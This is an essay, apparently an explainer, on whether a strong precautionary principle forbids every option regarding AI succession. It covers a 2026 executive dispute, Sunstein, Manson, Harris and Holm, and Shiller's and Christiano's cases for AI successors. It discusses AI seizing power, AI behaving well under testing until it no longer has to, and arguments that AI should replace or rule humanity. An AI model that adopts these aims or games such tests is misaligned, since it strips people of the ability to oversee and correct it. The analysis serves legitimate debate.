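# The paralysis objection to precaution about AI succession

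## What are the choices about AI succession, and who disputes them?

AI succession is the replacement of humans by AI systems as the beings who decide the long-term future, whether or not humans survive. The idea was long discussed mainly in fiction and philosophy, but by the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were arguing in public about whether anyone should ever allow it.

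Opponents of AI succession often appeal to precaution. They argue that giving up control of the future looks irreversible and might end in disaster, so nobody should do it without very good evidence that it is safe. The paralysis objection applies to the strictest form of this argument. Holding AI back or keeping it under human command forever might also end in disaster, so a rule that forbids every risk of disaster forbids every option, including doing nothing. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the options are, and people who argue about them often use one word for several different things.

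### Succession, handover and delegation

Some people would welcome AI succession even at humanity's expense. The journalist Sigal Samuel, quoted in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres 2026), describes AI successionists as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir. They think AI systems could become morally better than humans, so it is wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values, which means getting them to pursue what people want them to pursue. They accept that humans may go extinct as a result. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such beliefs spread, argues that they appeal to people because AI's risks are painful to think about, and an ideology that presents the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves some of that pain.

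Scott Alexander, an essayist who writes often about AI safety, complains that some critics of successionism lump successionists together with people who hold a quite different view. These people think that humans should put their own interests first, and that aligned AI systems in positions of authority might serve those interests well. Alexander finds this plausible. He compares the state to any other service provider, and if machines come to supply order, coordination and redistribution better than politicians do, he sees no reason to exempt politicians from automation. In what he calls true successionism, AI systems take over by killing people or trampling on their interests, and he regards preventing this as more or less the purpose of AI safety.

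Alexander defends handover, in which humans deliberately give AI systems lasting authority over major decisions. This view differs from successionism over whose interests count, but not necessarily over who ends up in charge. If humans hand over authority permanently and AI systems then decide the long-term future, AI succession has happened, even if those systems treat everyone kindly. Succession could also happen if AI systems seized power, or if humans gradually lost it without ever deciding to. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had both possibilities in mind when he said that companies must allow for accidental as well as intentional transfers of control, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

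Ordinary delegation differs from succession. A passenger who lets software drive the car has handed over a task but still chooses where to go. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. Goals form a hierarchy, in which lower-level goals (take the next left) help to achieve higher-level ones (reach the hospital), and someone can lose control at a low level while keeping it higher up. Whoever is in control must also be able to change the goals along the way. By this definition, the passenger has only delegated. Voters who could no longer dismiss or redirect an AI government might still get much of what they want, but they would no longer be setting the goals.

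Delegation can add up to a handover even if no single step is one. In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes how firms might remove human managers from one decision after another because humans slow them down, until people have lost their primacy over commerce without anyone choosing that result. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore wants governments to receive reports on how much of the relevant work companies have already automated.

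Torres also objects to the vocabulary. Many people in Silicon Valley who reject AI successionism, Torres argues, still want posthumans to replace the human species, provided the posthumans are transformed people, merged with machines or uploaded to computers. Such beings would have started out human, so their rise would not be AI succession in the plain sense, but it may still worry someone who wants the biological species to stay in charge.

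### The four options

Most proposals about powerful AI are versions or mixtures of four options:

- Accepting successors: humans build AI systems capable of running the world and let them run it, through a deliberate handover or by declining to resist.
- Enforced delay: governments stop or postpone the AI development that could lead to succession, under rules that they enforce worldwide.
- Permanent human control: companies and states build powerful AI, perhaps far more capable than any person, and humans keep the deciding authority for good.
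- A limited pause: development stops for a time, with narrow enforcement and a set date or condition for review.

Humans could keep permanent control of AI without checking every decision. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to use AI to monitor and control other AI, with aligned systems far enough ahead to stop misaligned ones from becoming able to endanger the world. Barak does not think the present path leads there. His plan would need some cap on the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to set one. So even an advocate of building powerful AI under human control may also want some form of delay.

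Delay needs worldwide enforcement because developers compete. If one company stops and its rivals continue, succession may arrive only slightly later. Some campaigners still want companies and countries to stop, even if they must do so alone, and to raise the alarm. Alexander calls this strategy "SURA", his shorthand for stopping unilaterally and raising awareness. He opposes it, partly because it includes no plan for what to do if the race continues. He does support a global pause, as Mowshowitz notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

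Alexander wants the world to slow AI development, and he also thinks that aligned AI systems might one day govern well. These views are consistent because delay and succession are separate choices. The first is about when and how fast anyone builds systems capable of taking over, and the second is about who has final authority once such systems exist. A government could enforce a thirty-year delay to prepare a better handover. A company could reject any handover and still build as fast as it can, which is close to what critics of the AI industry accuse its leaders of doing.

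The two choices also carry different dangers, so a concern about one does not address the other. Delay postpones any good that powerful AI might do, and enforcing it worldwide requires an authority with very broad powers. Refusing succession while still building the technology gives unprecedented power to whichever humans command it, and requires them to keep control indefinitely of systems that may outthink them.

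### Precaution, worst cases and catastrophe

A precautionary principle is a rule for deciding what to do when the evidence of danger is incomplete. Under the mildest versions, a lack of proof is no excuse for ignoring a serious threat. A strong precautionary principle requires people to reject any option that plausibly risks catastrophe, even without proof. Mowshowitz gives an everyday version that, unlike the strong principle, allows exceptions. He says that someone who is helping to build a thing that might kill everyone should perhaps stop, and needs a very good reason to continue.

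A worst-case rule compares options by their worst possible outcomes, however unlikely those outcomes are. The best known is maximin, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose one bet will either win £100 or lose £50, and another will either win £10 or nothing. Maximin picks the second bet because it cannot lose money, even if the first is nearly certain to win £100. Maximin ranks options against each other, whereas a strong precautionary principle holds each option to a fixed standard and so may reject them all.

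Either sort of rule needs an account of how bad an outcome can be, and in this debate "catastrophe" covers more than death. It includes human extinction, which Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at the AI company Anthropic, meant when he wrote in September 2026 that AI "could kill all humans" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*). It also includes permanent tyranny, meaning rule by a person, group or machine that nobody can ever remove. That would be a case of lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to change. Finally, it includes a future with survivors of some kind but little of value or a great deal of suffering, such as a galaxy full of machines that feel nothing or minds that feel mostly pain.

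The end of human rule is not itself on that list, though many people would put it there. If succession were a catastrophe by definition, precaution would rule it out and the debate would be over before anyone had asked what the successors would do.

### The dispute of late 2026

Ball first set out his worry in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. He fears what he sees as a half-spoken assumption that human primacy is going to end, which he calls the "silent consensus."

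Other opponents spoke up in November. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit, Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. The Straits Times also quotes him as saying that curing cancer in exchange for all human agency and control is "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, responded to a mathematical breakthrough by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, by posting on X that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Neither man accused Anthropic by name of wanting a handover.

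Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed people in reporting that many at Anthropic think humans should give up part of their say over decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far beyond human ability. Some of these people, described as familiar with internal discussions, spoke of a consensus "among some employees" that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. It is unclear how many employees this means. But an Anthropic spokesperson said on the record that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has often advocated human control of AI, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Ball, also on the record, said the expectation of handover is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that people "don't always think it's good".

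Mills also gathered remarks that Amodei had made under his own name. His comment in February that society will want to "turn it over" to AI in life-critical and safety-critical cases seems to be about delegation. His remark in 2024 that AI systems would lead research projects and order humans around reads as a forecast. The passage closest to handover is in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he describes, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on principles derived from human values. He has also said that there will be many cases in which humans should stay in charge even though they make worse decisions.

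Amodei replied the same day in a long post on X, which NDTV Profit prints in full in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He denied believing that humans should surrender their free will to AI, calling the suggestion absurd, and said that the old case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", since self-determination matters more than efficiency. He objected that the article confuses AI that runs the world with AI that carries out particular tasks from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a drug. His view of AI doing such tasks is mixed. For instance, he wants possible limits on using AI to build the next generation of AI, and said that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to do this without meaningful human supervision. He defended his earlier remark about autonomous weapons but did not address the passage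 on distributing resources.

A spokesperson told Castro that Axios stood by its reporting. Mowshowitz, a critic of the AI companies' plans, thinks the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to an exception was a 2023 company slide, not a statement by Amodei himself. He also suspects that "top AI executives" in the Axios report mostly means people at OpenAI, a competitor. This is a guess, but it is a reason to treat the anonymous claims with some care. The alignment researcher Jan Leike has also disavowed the silent consensus.

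Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is sound, but it doesn't resolve Ball's worry about many small delegations. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market debut, stated that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September and that each new version speeds up development of the next. Amodei argued that rival companies sell much the same automation while repeating slogans about human agency. Castro likewise finds that the executives differ less in practice than their rhetoric suggests.

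None of the executives in this dispute defends handover. Other people do, some of them reluctantly. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who expects a benevolent AI to rule over a permanently disempowered humanity. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought nobody could stop superintelligence any longer, and he feared that everyone might die instead.

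His remark shows why it is awkward to argue from precaution here. Handover might end in extinction or in a tyranny that no one can undo, which seems reason enough for a cautious person to refuse it, yet the employee favoured it as the safer course. Enforced delay might set up a worldwide authority that never gives up its powers. The Harvard Salient objects that even Ball's milder programme of restrictions and incentives would leave AI in the hands of a few companies or the state. Permanent human control might give a handful of people command of armies that never mutiny, or it might fail. A limited pause might expire with nothing solved and the race still on. Mowshowitz concludes that every alternative to handover is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all, and somebody would have to enforce that too. If the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough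 to rule out handover, it seems to rule out the other options as well.

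## Why would a strong precautionary rule forbid every choice?

The paralysis objection is older than the dispute about AI succession. Legal scholars and philosophers set it out in detail in the early 2000s, in debates about drinking water, genetically modified crops and climate change. It has since become a standard complaint. The first of the main objections listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* is that such principles cannot guide decisions.

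### Sunstein's argument

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), arranges the many published versions of the principle from weak to strong. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, is a weak version. Under it, governments facing serious or irreversible damage should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay cost-effective measures. Sunstein accepts this version. People buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn down, and sensible governments also act before they are certain.

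Strong versions require much more. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists, scientists and officials issued in 1998, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, however slight, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity. Under the United Nations World Charter for Nature (1982), activities should not go ahead until people fully understand their possible harmful effects. For his argument, Sunstein takes the strong principle to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. He adds a minimal test of scientific plausibility, so one person's odd worry is not enough.

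Sunstein thinks a strong precautionary rule would forbid the same spending it requires if spending money on every remote danger would make a country poor, since poverty is bad for people's health. He partly agrees with the usual complaint that the rule would bankrupt anyone who followed it, but thinks that complaint misses this contradiction.

This is one of several ways in which regulation creates risks of its own. It can also deprive people of benefits. A government that requires years of testing before it allows a new medicine protects some patients from bad drugs, but others die waiting for good ones. Regulation can also push people towards dangerous substitutes. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and some of the materials that replace asbestos also cause cancer. Sunstein concludes that in the cases people care about, every course of action carries some risk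 that the strong principle forbids. His objection is that the principle gives no guidance, rather than bad guidance, because it rules out regulation, inaction and everything in between.

Sunstein's example of arsenic in drinking water shows how this happens. The American limit was 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration wanted to cut it to 10. Scientists disagreed about how dangerous such small amounts are. In the worst case, the old limit might kill over a hundred people a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. *The Paralyzing Principle*, his shorter 2002 version of the argument, puts that low figure at six.

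Under the strong principle, officials can't keep the old limit, since a hundred deaths a year is a plausible risk. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency had warned that the cost of removing arsenic was forcing some water companies to close, and that their customers then dug private wells with even worse water. Sunstein also cites estimates that regulation causes one death for every $7 million to $50 million it costs, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. At $200 million a year, that is between four and nearly thirty deaths annually. So officials can't adopt the new limit either. A compromise of 25 parts per billion would leave some arsenic in the water and still cost money, so the principle rules that out too.

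Sunstein doesn't vouch for these estimates, and he says that researchers dispute the link between regulatory costs and deaths. His argument doesn't require him to vouch for them, because anyone who acts on speculative evidence about arsenic must also consider speculative evidence that the cost of removing it leads to deaths.

An official who weighed the two sides could compare the range of lives saved with the range of lives lost, make her best guess and choose a limit. She can't do this under the strong principle, because it treats each risk as a reason to prohibit, regardless of what is on the other side. Sunstein accepts that someone could amend the principle to allow weighing, but says it would then look much like ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

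Sunstein's argument doesn't automatically carry over to AI succession. He makes paralysis easy to prove by letting almost any harm trigger the principle. The strong precautionary principle in the succession debate applies only to catastrophes, and thirty deaths a year would not count as one. It therefore forbids every option only if each one could lead to a catastrophe.

### Manson and the many gods

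The philosopher Neil Manson made an argument specifically about catastrophes. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) summarises his analysis, which breaks every version of the principle into three parts. The damage condition specifies the kind of harm that an activity might cause. The knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm. The remedy specifies what they should do if both conditions hold. Different choices for these parts produce different versions of the principle, from a duty to fund more research to an outright ban.

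The catastrophe principle, as Manson calls it, combines a very severe damage condition with a very lax knowledge condition. The harm must be catastrophic, but it is enough that, for all anyone knows, the activity might cause it. Manson objects that, for all anyone knows, the remedy might also cause a catastrophe. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017), a draft workshop paper, repeats one of Manson's examples. High carbon emissions might ruin the planet, but cutting them might cause a worldwide depression, bring militarist governments to power and lead to nuclear war. This story isn't likely, but the catastrophe principle doesn't require a catastrophe to be likely.

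Turner and Hartzell point out that Manson's objection parallels a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in the Christian God, because believers would lose little if he did not exist, while unbelievers might suffer forever if he did. Critics answered that there might instead be a god who rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe only to avoid punishment. Belief and unbelief both risk eternal suffering, so people can't choose between them by trying to avoid that risk.

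Rendall thinks this problem has a solution when the stakes are finite. The expected value of an outcome is its value multiplied by its probability. If hell is infinitely bad, any chance of it gives an infinitely bad expected value, so every option that carries some chance of hell has the same expected value. Rendall holds that human extinction would be enormously but only finitely bad, so probabilities matter again. A one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction is a thousand times worse than a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance. Since high emissions are much more likely to ruin the future than emissions cuts are, a cautious person should cut emissions.

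This is a good answer for people who weigh probabilities, but not for defenders of the catastrophe principle, which requires the same remedy for a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance as for a one-in-a-hundred chance. They could raise the knowledge condition to exclude far-fetched stories. But Turner and Hartzell warn that if the principle demands too much evidence, it stops applying to the uncertain cases people wanted it for.

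The strong precautionary principle about AI succession falls between these extremes. It applies only to plausible risks, so it would probably not cover Manson's route from emissions cuts to nuclear war. Rendall suggests that precaution should cover only a few apocalyptic threats, where people understand how the disaster would come about and have reason to think that acting is more dangerous than abstaining. If only one option for AI had a plausible route to catastrophe, the principle would forbid only that option, and there would be no paralysis. The objection therefore depends on evidence about the dangers of succession and its alternatives, and a thought experiment cannot provide that evidence.

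### The dispute about life extension

Also in 2002, the bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm made a similar argument about life-extending treatments, which might change human life far more than cleaner water would. Another bioethicist, Walter Glannon, had argued against the widespread use of such treatments, and Harris and Holm took him to be relying on a precautionary principle. They replied that delay also does harm, because people will go on falling ill and dying when the new treatments might have saved them. A principle that requires people to prevent harm by delaying the treatments would also require them to prevent the harm of delay, and so to stop following the principle. Harris and Holm called this the paradox of precaution.

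Life extension resembles AI succession more closely than arsenic does. If it works, abandoning it would lead to an enormous number of deaths over time, though people would die at roughly the ages they do now. It matters a great deal in the debate about AI whether such familiar harms should count as much as harms from something new, because delaying AI may also delay cures.

The philosopher Per Sandin defended the principle against Harris and Holm, and Holm summarises Sandin's criticisms in *Reply to Sandin* (2006) before answering them. Sandin mainly objected that Harris and Holm read the principle too literally. He argued that it does forbid everything if taken without context, but that people who apply it specify which threats matter, how much evidence they need and how they will respond. He said courts and officials in the European Union had been doing this for years and were getting better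 at it.

Holm was unimpressed by the European example because the European Commission was relying on the principle in trade disputes with the United States, and so had an interest in saying that it works. He also found a treaty that seems to support the literal reading. In 1992, the countries around the Baltic Sea agreed to take preventive measures against anything put into the sea that might endanger health, damage marine life, spoil amenities or interfere with other legitimate uses, even without conclusive evidence. And he pointed out that the version of the principle he and Harris had attacked already contained the details Sandin wanted. It applied to serious harm to health or the environment that nobody could reverse or remedy, and it called for measures such as a moratorium or a ban even if the harm was unlikely.

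The two sides also disagreed about whether the principle is a rule for what to believe. Harris and Holm had argued that it would give people many false beliefs if it made them give extra weight to evidence of danger. Sandin replied that nobody holds it in that form, and that people use it to decide which claims to act on. Holm answered that acting on false claims is no better. But it can be reasonable to act on a claim that is probably false. A person who takes an umbrella because of a forecast that will probably turn out wrong isn't making a mistake if the umbrella is light and getting soaked is unpleasant.

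Holm also returns to the original paper's example of genetically modified plants. Before anyone had made such a plant, he says, scientists had already identified serious risks on reasonable grounds. A ban at that stage would have prevented the experiments that could have shown whether the risks were real. The same would have been true at every later step, so specifying the threat and the evidence more carefully would not have helped. He concludes that no amount of context can make the principle coherent.

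He has shown that some quite detailed versions of the rule still go wrong, but not that all of them must. His example assumes that a small laboratory experiment threatens serious harm, just as a field full of the crop might. A rule that banned planting the field but allowed the experiment could let scientists gather evidence step by step.

The example also concerns a different kind of paralysis from the one that matters for AI succession. Someone who can't take the next step in developing a plant can still leave the plant undeveloped. Likewise, a rule that stopped AI research at the first alarming model would give a clear instruction to stop. The dilemma comes from the paradox of precaution, in which stopping is dangerous too.

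### The argument applied to AI succession

With these pieces in place, the objection runs as follows:

1. People must reject any option that plausibly risks catastrophe, even without proof (the strong precautionary principle).
2. Accepting AI successors plausibly risks catastrophe.
3. Enforced delay plausibly risks catastrophe.
4. Permanent human control of powerful AI plausibly risks catastrophe.
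5. A limited pause plausibly risks catastrophe.
6. Every available course of action is one of these four or a mixture that inherits a catastrophic risk from them.
7. Therefore, people must reject every available course of action.
8. People cannot avoid taking some course of action.
9. Therefore, the principle cannot tell them what to do.

The rule would also forbid doing nothing. If governments make no decision and companies carry on as they are, either AI systems will come to decide the long-term future or some group of humans will keep command of them, and the rule would forbid both outcomes.

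Manson's three parts show what would have to be true of each main option for the argument to work. The entries under "knowledge condition" are claims that the argument assumes for now, and they still need evidence.

| Option | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting successors | Human extinction, permanent tyranny by machines, or a future of little value | It is plausible that the successors' aims turn out badly and that nobody can take power back from them | Do not hand over authority, and do not build systems that could seize it |
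| Enforced delay | Permanent tyranny by the authority that enforces the delay, or a catastrophe that AI could have prevented | It is plausible that worldwide enforcement needs sweeping powers that nobody later gives up, or that a disaster arrives first | Do not enforce the delay, and let development continue |
| Permanent human control | Permanent tyranny by the people who command the AI, or a catastrophic failure of control | It is plausible that a few people use obedient AI to make themselves impossible to remove, or that control fails after many years | Do not keep final authority in human hands, or do not build the AI at all |

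Each remedy leads back to an option ruled out elsewhere in the table. People who refuse to accept successors must either hold the technology back or keep control of it. If they refuse to hold it back, they must decide whether humans or machines will be in charge. If they then refuse to leave humans in charge, they must again choose between handing control to machines and not building them. A limited pause postpones the choice, but a rival might develop AI in secret, or the pause might end with nothing solved.

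The remedies in the table are all forms of abstaining, which the strong principle demands. Turner and Hartzell note that a precaution can also make a harm less likely, reduce the damage if it happens or prepare to repair it afterwards. Such measures might make any of the options safer, but the strong principle permits an option only if no plausible risk of catastrophe remains.

### What the objection has to assume

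Step 1 assumes that the rule prohibits options rather than ranking them. Sunstein considers the suggestion that people who appeal to precaution really mean the worst-case rule maximin, which he calls "minimax". He replies that maximin is a different principle, and that anyone who believes in it should defend it under its own name. The distinction matters for AI because a ranking can put four dangerous options in order. If extinction is worse than tyranny, for instance, a rule that ranks might favour an option that risks only tyranny over one that risks extinction, whereas the strong principle rejects both.

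The argument also holds every option to the same standard of evidence. Someone who counts speculation as enough evidence against AI successors, but demands detailed proof that a worldwide enforcement agency would turn tyrannical, avoids paralysis only by using two standards. A more defensible approach is to use one standard and require enough evidence of harm that some options are permitted. The philosopher Daniel Steel defends precaution in roughly this way, by adjusting the principle's conditions until it no longer forbids the precautions it recommends.

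To forbid every choice, the rule must also exempt no option. If human control were exempt, the rule would forbid succession and permit human control. Many people feel that leaving things as they are, or leaving humans in charge, needs no defence, and Sunstein suspects that precaution often seems to give guidance only because people worry more about losing what they have than about missing what they might gain. But an exemption would need an argument, and the danger of succession alone isn't enough if human control is dangerous too.

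Finally, the list of options has to be complete. In Sunstein's example of nuclear power, a country that fears both reactors and coal might turn to solar power. He acknowledges this in a footnote but answers that the alternatives have problems of feasibility and expense. Those are good reasons to doubt that solar power could do the job (at least in 2003), but expense isn't a catastrophe, so a principle that forbids only catastrophic risks would allow an expensive third option if it were really available. Someone could show that step 6 fails in the same way by finding an expensive but safe way to handle AI, provided people could get there without taking a catastrophic risk along the way.

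A defender of the principle might instead accept that every option is forbidden and say that the situation is tragic, because people will do wrong whatever they do. This is consistent, but people would still need some other principle to decide which wrong to choose.

### A duty to regulate AI

A recent legal argument shows the temptation to apply precaution to only one side. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) claim that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They argue that the precautionary principle has spread from environmental law to public health and dangerous technologies, and is now a general principle of international law. Many experts fear a serious and irreversible disaster from AI and others disagree, but under the principle this uncertainty does not justify waiting. They say the right to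 life, which human rights treaties protect, then gives international courts and monitoring bodies a way to hold states to their duty.

Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers dispute how much the principle demands. On a weaker reading, it permits states to regulate but doesn't require them to. Druzin and colleagues also concede that requiring developers to prove their products safe does not yet have enough international support. They still find the requirement logical, and say that states should keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential harms, including any threat to human existence.

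Druzin and colleagues quote Sunstein's statement of the paralysis objection. They answer that Sunstein himself makes room for precaution in his later book *Laws of Fear* (2005), where he proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. They think AI is such a risk.

In the article's discussion of costs and benefits, the drawbacks of regulation are lost innovation, slower economic growth and weaker competitiveness. These look small compared with extinction, but the comparison is incomplete if regulation can also end in catastrophe. An earlier part of the article has a similar gap. It sorts possible futures into a grid by whether AI is under control and whether it is aligned, and in the best one "we" control an AI that helps humanity flourish. The grid has no place for an AI that obeys a few people at everyone else's expense.

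Suppose that regulation has to pass the same test as AI. The parts of the duty that require states to exchange information, investigate risks and cooperate would probably pass, because it is hard to think of a plausible way for them to lead to permanent tyranny. A worldwide ban that lasts until developers can prove their systems safe would probably fail, because it might last forever and would need an authority able to find and stop forbidden research in every country. If developers must show that their systems carry no catastrophic risk, governments must show the same of their enforcement, and neither is likely to succeed.

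The Anti-Catastrophe Principle does not settle the matter by itself either, since nobody can assign a reliable probability to a permanent world tyranny. The weak principle in the Rio Declaration is less vulnerable to the objection, because it only rules out using uncertainty as an excuse for putting off cost-effective measures. Holm asks how anyone could know that a measure is cost-effective when the facts are so uncertain. A rough estimate may be good enough for cheap measures such as sharing information. But for measures strong enough to prevent AI succession everywhere, states would need to weigh the danger of enforcement against the danger of the AI, and the strong principle gives them no way to do so.

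## What could go catastrophically wrong if AI successors take over?

Opponents of AI succession find step 2 of the paralysis argument the easiest to believe. It says that accepting AI successors plausibly risks catastrophe. But the precautionary rule applies only if that risk meets both Manson's damage condition and Manson's knowledge condition. People who fear succession usually have human deaths in mind. Successors might also spare every human and still leave the long-term future close to worthless, and the evidence for that possibility is different from the evidence that they would kill people.

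### How successors could be bad

Successors could harm or discard humans without hating them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, expect the goals of very powerful AI systems to conflict with human goals because resources are scarce and humans plan to keep AI under control. Successors might also harm people without killing them. Chin and colleagues describe Bales's (2024) classification of three ways this might happen. AI systems might dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Disenfranchisement is more or less the same as AI succession, but permanent domination would be a catastrophe.

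Matthew Barnett, a critic of the usual case for AI risk, expects something much milder in his series of short posts, *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He thinks unaligned AI systems will join society, campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, and that humans may well gain from the trade. This is plausible as long as AI systems need human institutions. But Barnett doesn't deny that they will become smarter than humans, and once they are also strong enough to take what they want, they will keep trading only if they have some other reason to.

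Successors could also lack conscious experience. They might write novels, run hospitals and report enjoying themselves without feeling anything. On the common view that only beings with experiences can fare well or badly, a galaxy populated only by them would contain no welfare.

Successors could also be conscious and contented but spend the future on something pointless. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this worry in his 2018 post *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, which a commenter quotes under Barnett's *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023). Christiano says optimists think of AI systems as children whose strange art will spread through the universe. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of some machine version of profit.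 That might be valuable, but it isn't obviously so. He adds that "neither of those analogies is remotely accurate", and that a slogan can't settle the matter.

People with different theories of value will disagree about which of these outcomes are failures. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, would have no objection to a happy PepsiCo. Someone who thinks that satisfying desires is what matters might find some value even in unconscious machines that achieve their goals. The failures also combine in unexpected ways. Unconscious rulers who wanted other beings to flourish might fill the galaxy with happy people. Conscious rulers who didn't care about suffering might build vast numbers of lesser machines to work for them, and make those machines feel pain if that were an efficient way to control them.

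### What people could find out before a handover

People could detect some harmful successors in advance, because harm shows up in behaviour. Developers can put a system in situations where it would benefit from cheating or grabbing resources, and watch what it does. Bad behaviour is strong evidence of a problem, but good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety, since a system that understood the test could behave well until it no longer had to. Barnett compares this to asking a person what they would do as world dictator, and suspects that the answer would often differ from what they actually did with the power. He means that AI systems are no worse than humans in this respect, but that does little to reassure anyone deciding whether to give a system that much power.

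Pointless aims are partly visible too. People can ask a system about its aims and check the answer against its choices, but then they have to judge whether those aims are worth having. That would be easy for an obsession with paperclips but hard for a way of life no human had imagined, and people might disagree about it for good reasons. Successors might also change their aims once they began to redesign themselves, so a judgement that was correct at the handover might not stay correct.

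If AI successors lacked consciousness, people might never detect the failure. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), sketches a basic argument that machines could be conscious. If artificial parts can do the work of neurons, someone could combine them into a creature that acts as humans do. And if similar processes produce similar behaviour, people have reason to infer similar experiences, as they already do with other animals. Shiller admits that this last step is open to debate. The inference is also weaker for a language model than for an artificial brain. A language model learns to produce text from enormous amounts of it, including countless descriptions of feelings by people who had them, so it could talk convincingly about feelings whether or not it had any. Unconscious successors could therefore go on claiming to have feelings forever after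 a handover.

### Shiller's case for replacing humanity

Shiller's case for replacing humanity depends on artificial minds being capable of consciousness. Under his Artificial Replacement Thesis, people should engineer their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to artificial creatures once they can design ones that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently. Nobody would have to die early. Each human generation might be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Shiller opposes forcing this on people who don't want it. He claims only that it would be the good and decent thing for the species to do, and leaves open whether it is a duty.

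Shiller starts from a principle that many people accept, that it is wrong to gain a little for ourselves when future generations would lose far more, even if our choice also affects who will be born. Anyone who thinks it wrong to heat the planet for profit probably believes something like this. Shiller argues that people who accept this principle must also accept a principle of beneficence, that people should greatly improve the lives of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice.

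The obvious reply, that harming people is worse than failing to help them, is hard to apply to policies that change who is born. Such a policy usually doesn't make any particular future person worse off, since without it that person would never have existed. A duty not to harm the future must then be a duty not to choose the worse-off of two possible populations, and Shiller can't see how to separate this from a duty to choose the better-off one. He also points out that almost every policy with distant effects does some harm. If harms counted and benefits didn't, people might have to reject policies that were good on the whole, a problem similar to the paralysis objection.

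Shiller argues that human lives fall well short of the best possible. Evolution favoured traits that kept people's ancestors alive, whether or not they made anyone happy, so humans age, treat each other cruelly and want things they can't have. He replies to three objections. If some hardship makes a life better, designers could give artificial creatures the right amount, which humans are unlikely to have by luck. If medicine could remove human flaws, creating new beings from scratch would probably still be easier, and improved humans would still need farmland. And if humans add valuable variety to the world, a few small communities could preserve it.

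These replies are good if, as Shiller assumes, people will be able to create minds with any morally relevant trait they like, including consciousness, and will find it comparatively easy to leave out human vices. People could then avoid all three ways in which successors might be bad. His argument is therefore a strong reason to deny that the end of human rule is a catastrophe by definition, but it doesn't show that a real handover would be safe. Shiller accepts that sceptics may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, and he calls it very reasonable to doubt that anyone could ever know whether artificial minds exist. Someone with this doubt can't easily accept that replacement would sacrifice little, because it would risk all future welfare on an unanswered question in the philosophy of mind.

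In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher makes a less drastic proposal. He argues that creating beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This is a reason to create such beings, and perhaps to treat them well, but people could do both without giving these beings the final say over the future.

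### Christiano's case for some successors

Christiano would prefer aligned AI to any unaligned successor, but he asks whether some unaligned AI would be good enough that people should be willing to hand it the future. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* describes this as the possibility that such an AI has moral value by its own standards and even by ours. The idea makes more sense given that Christiano uses "aligned" narrowly, for AI that tries to do what its users want. Most decent people are unaligned in this sense, as they have their own goals, and some of those goals are good.

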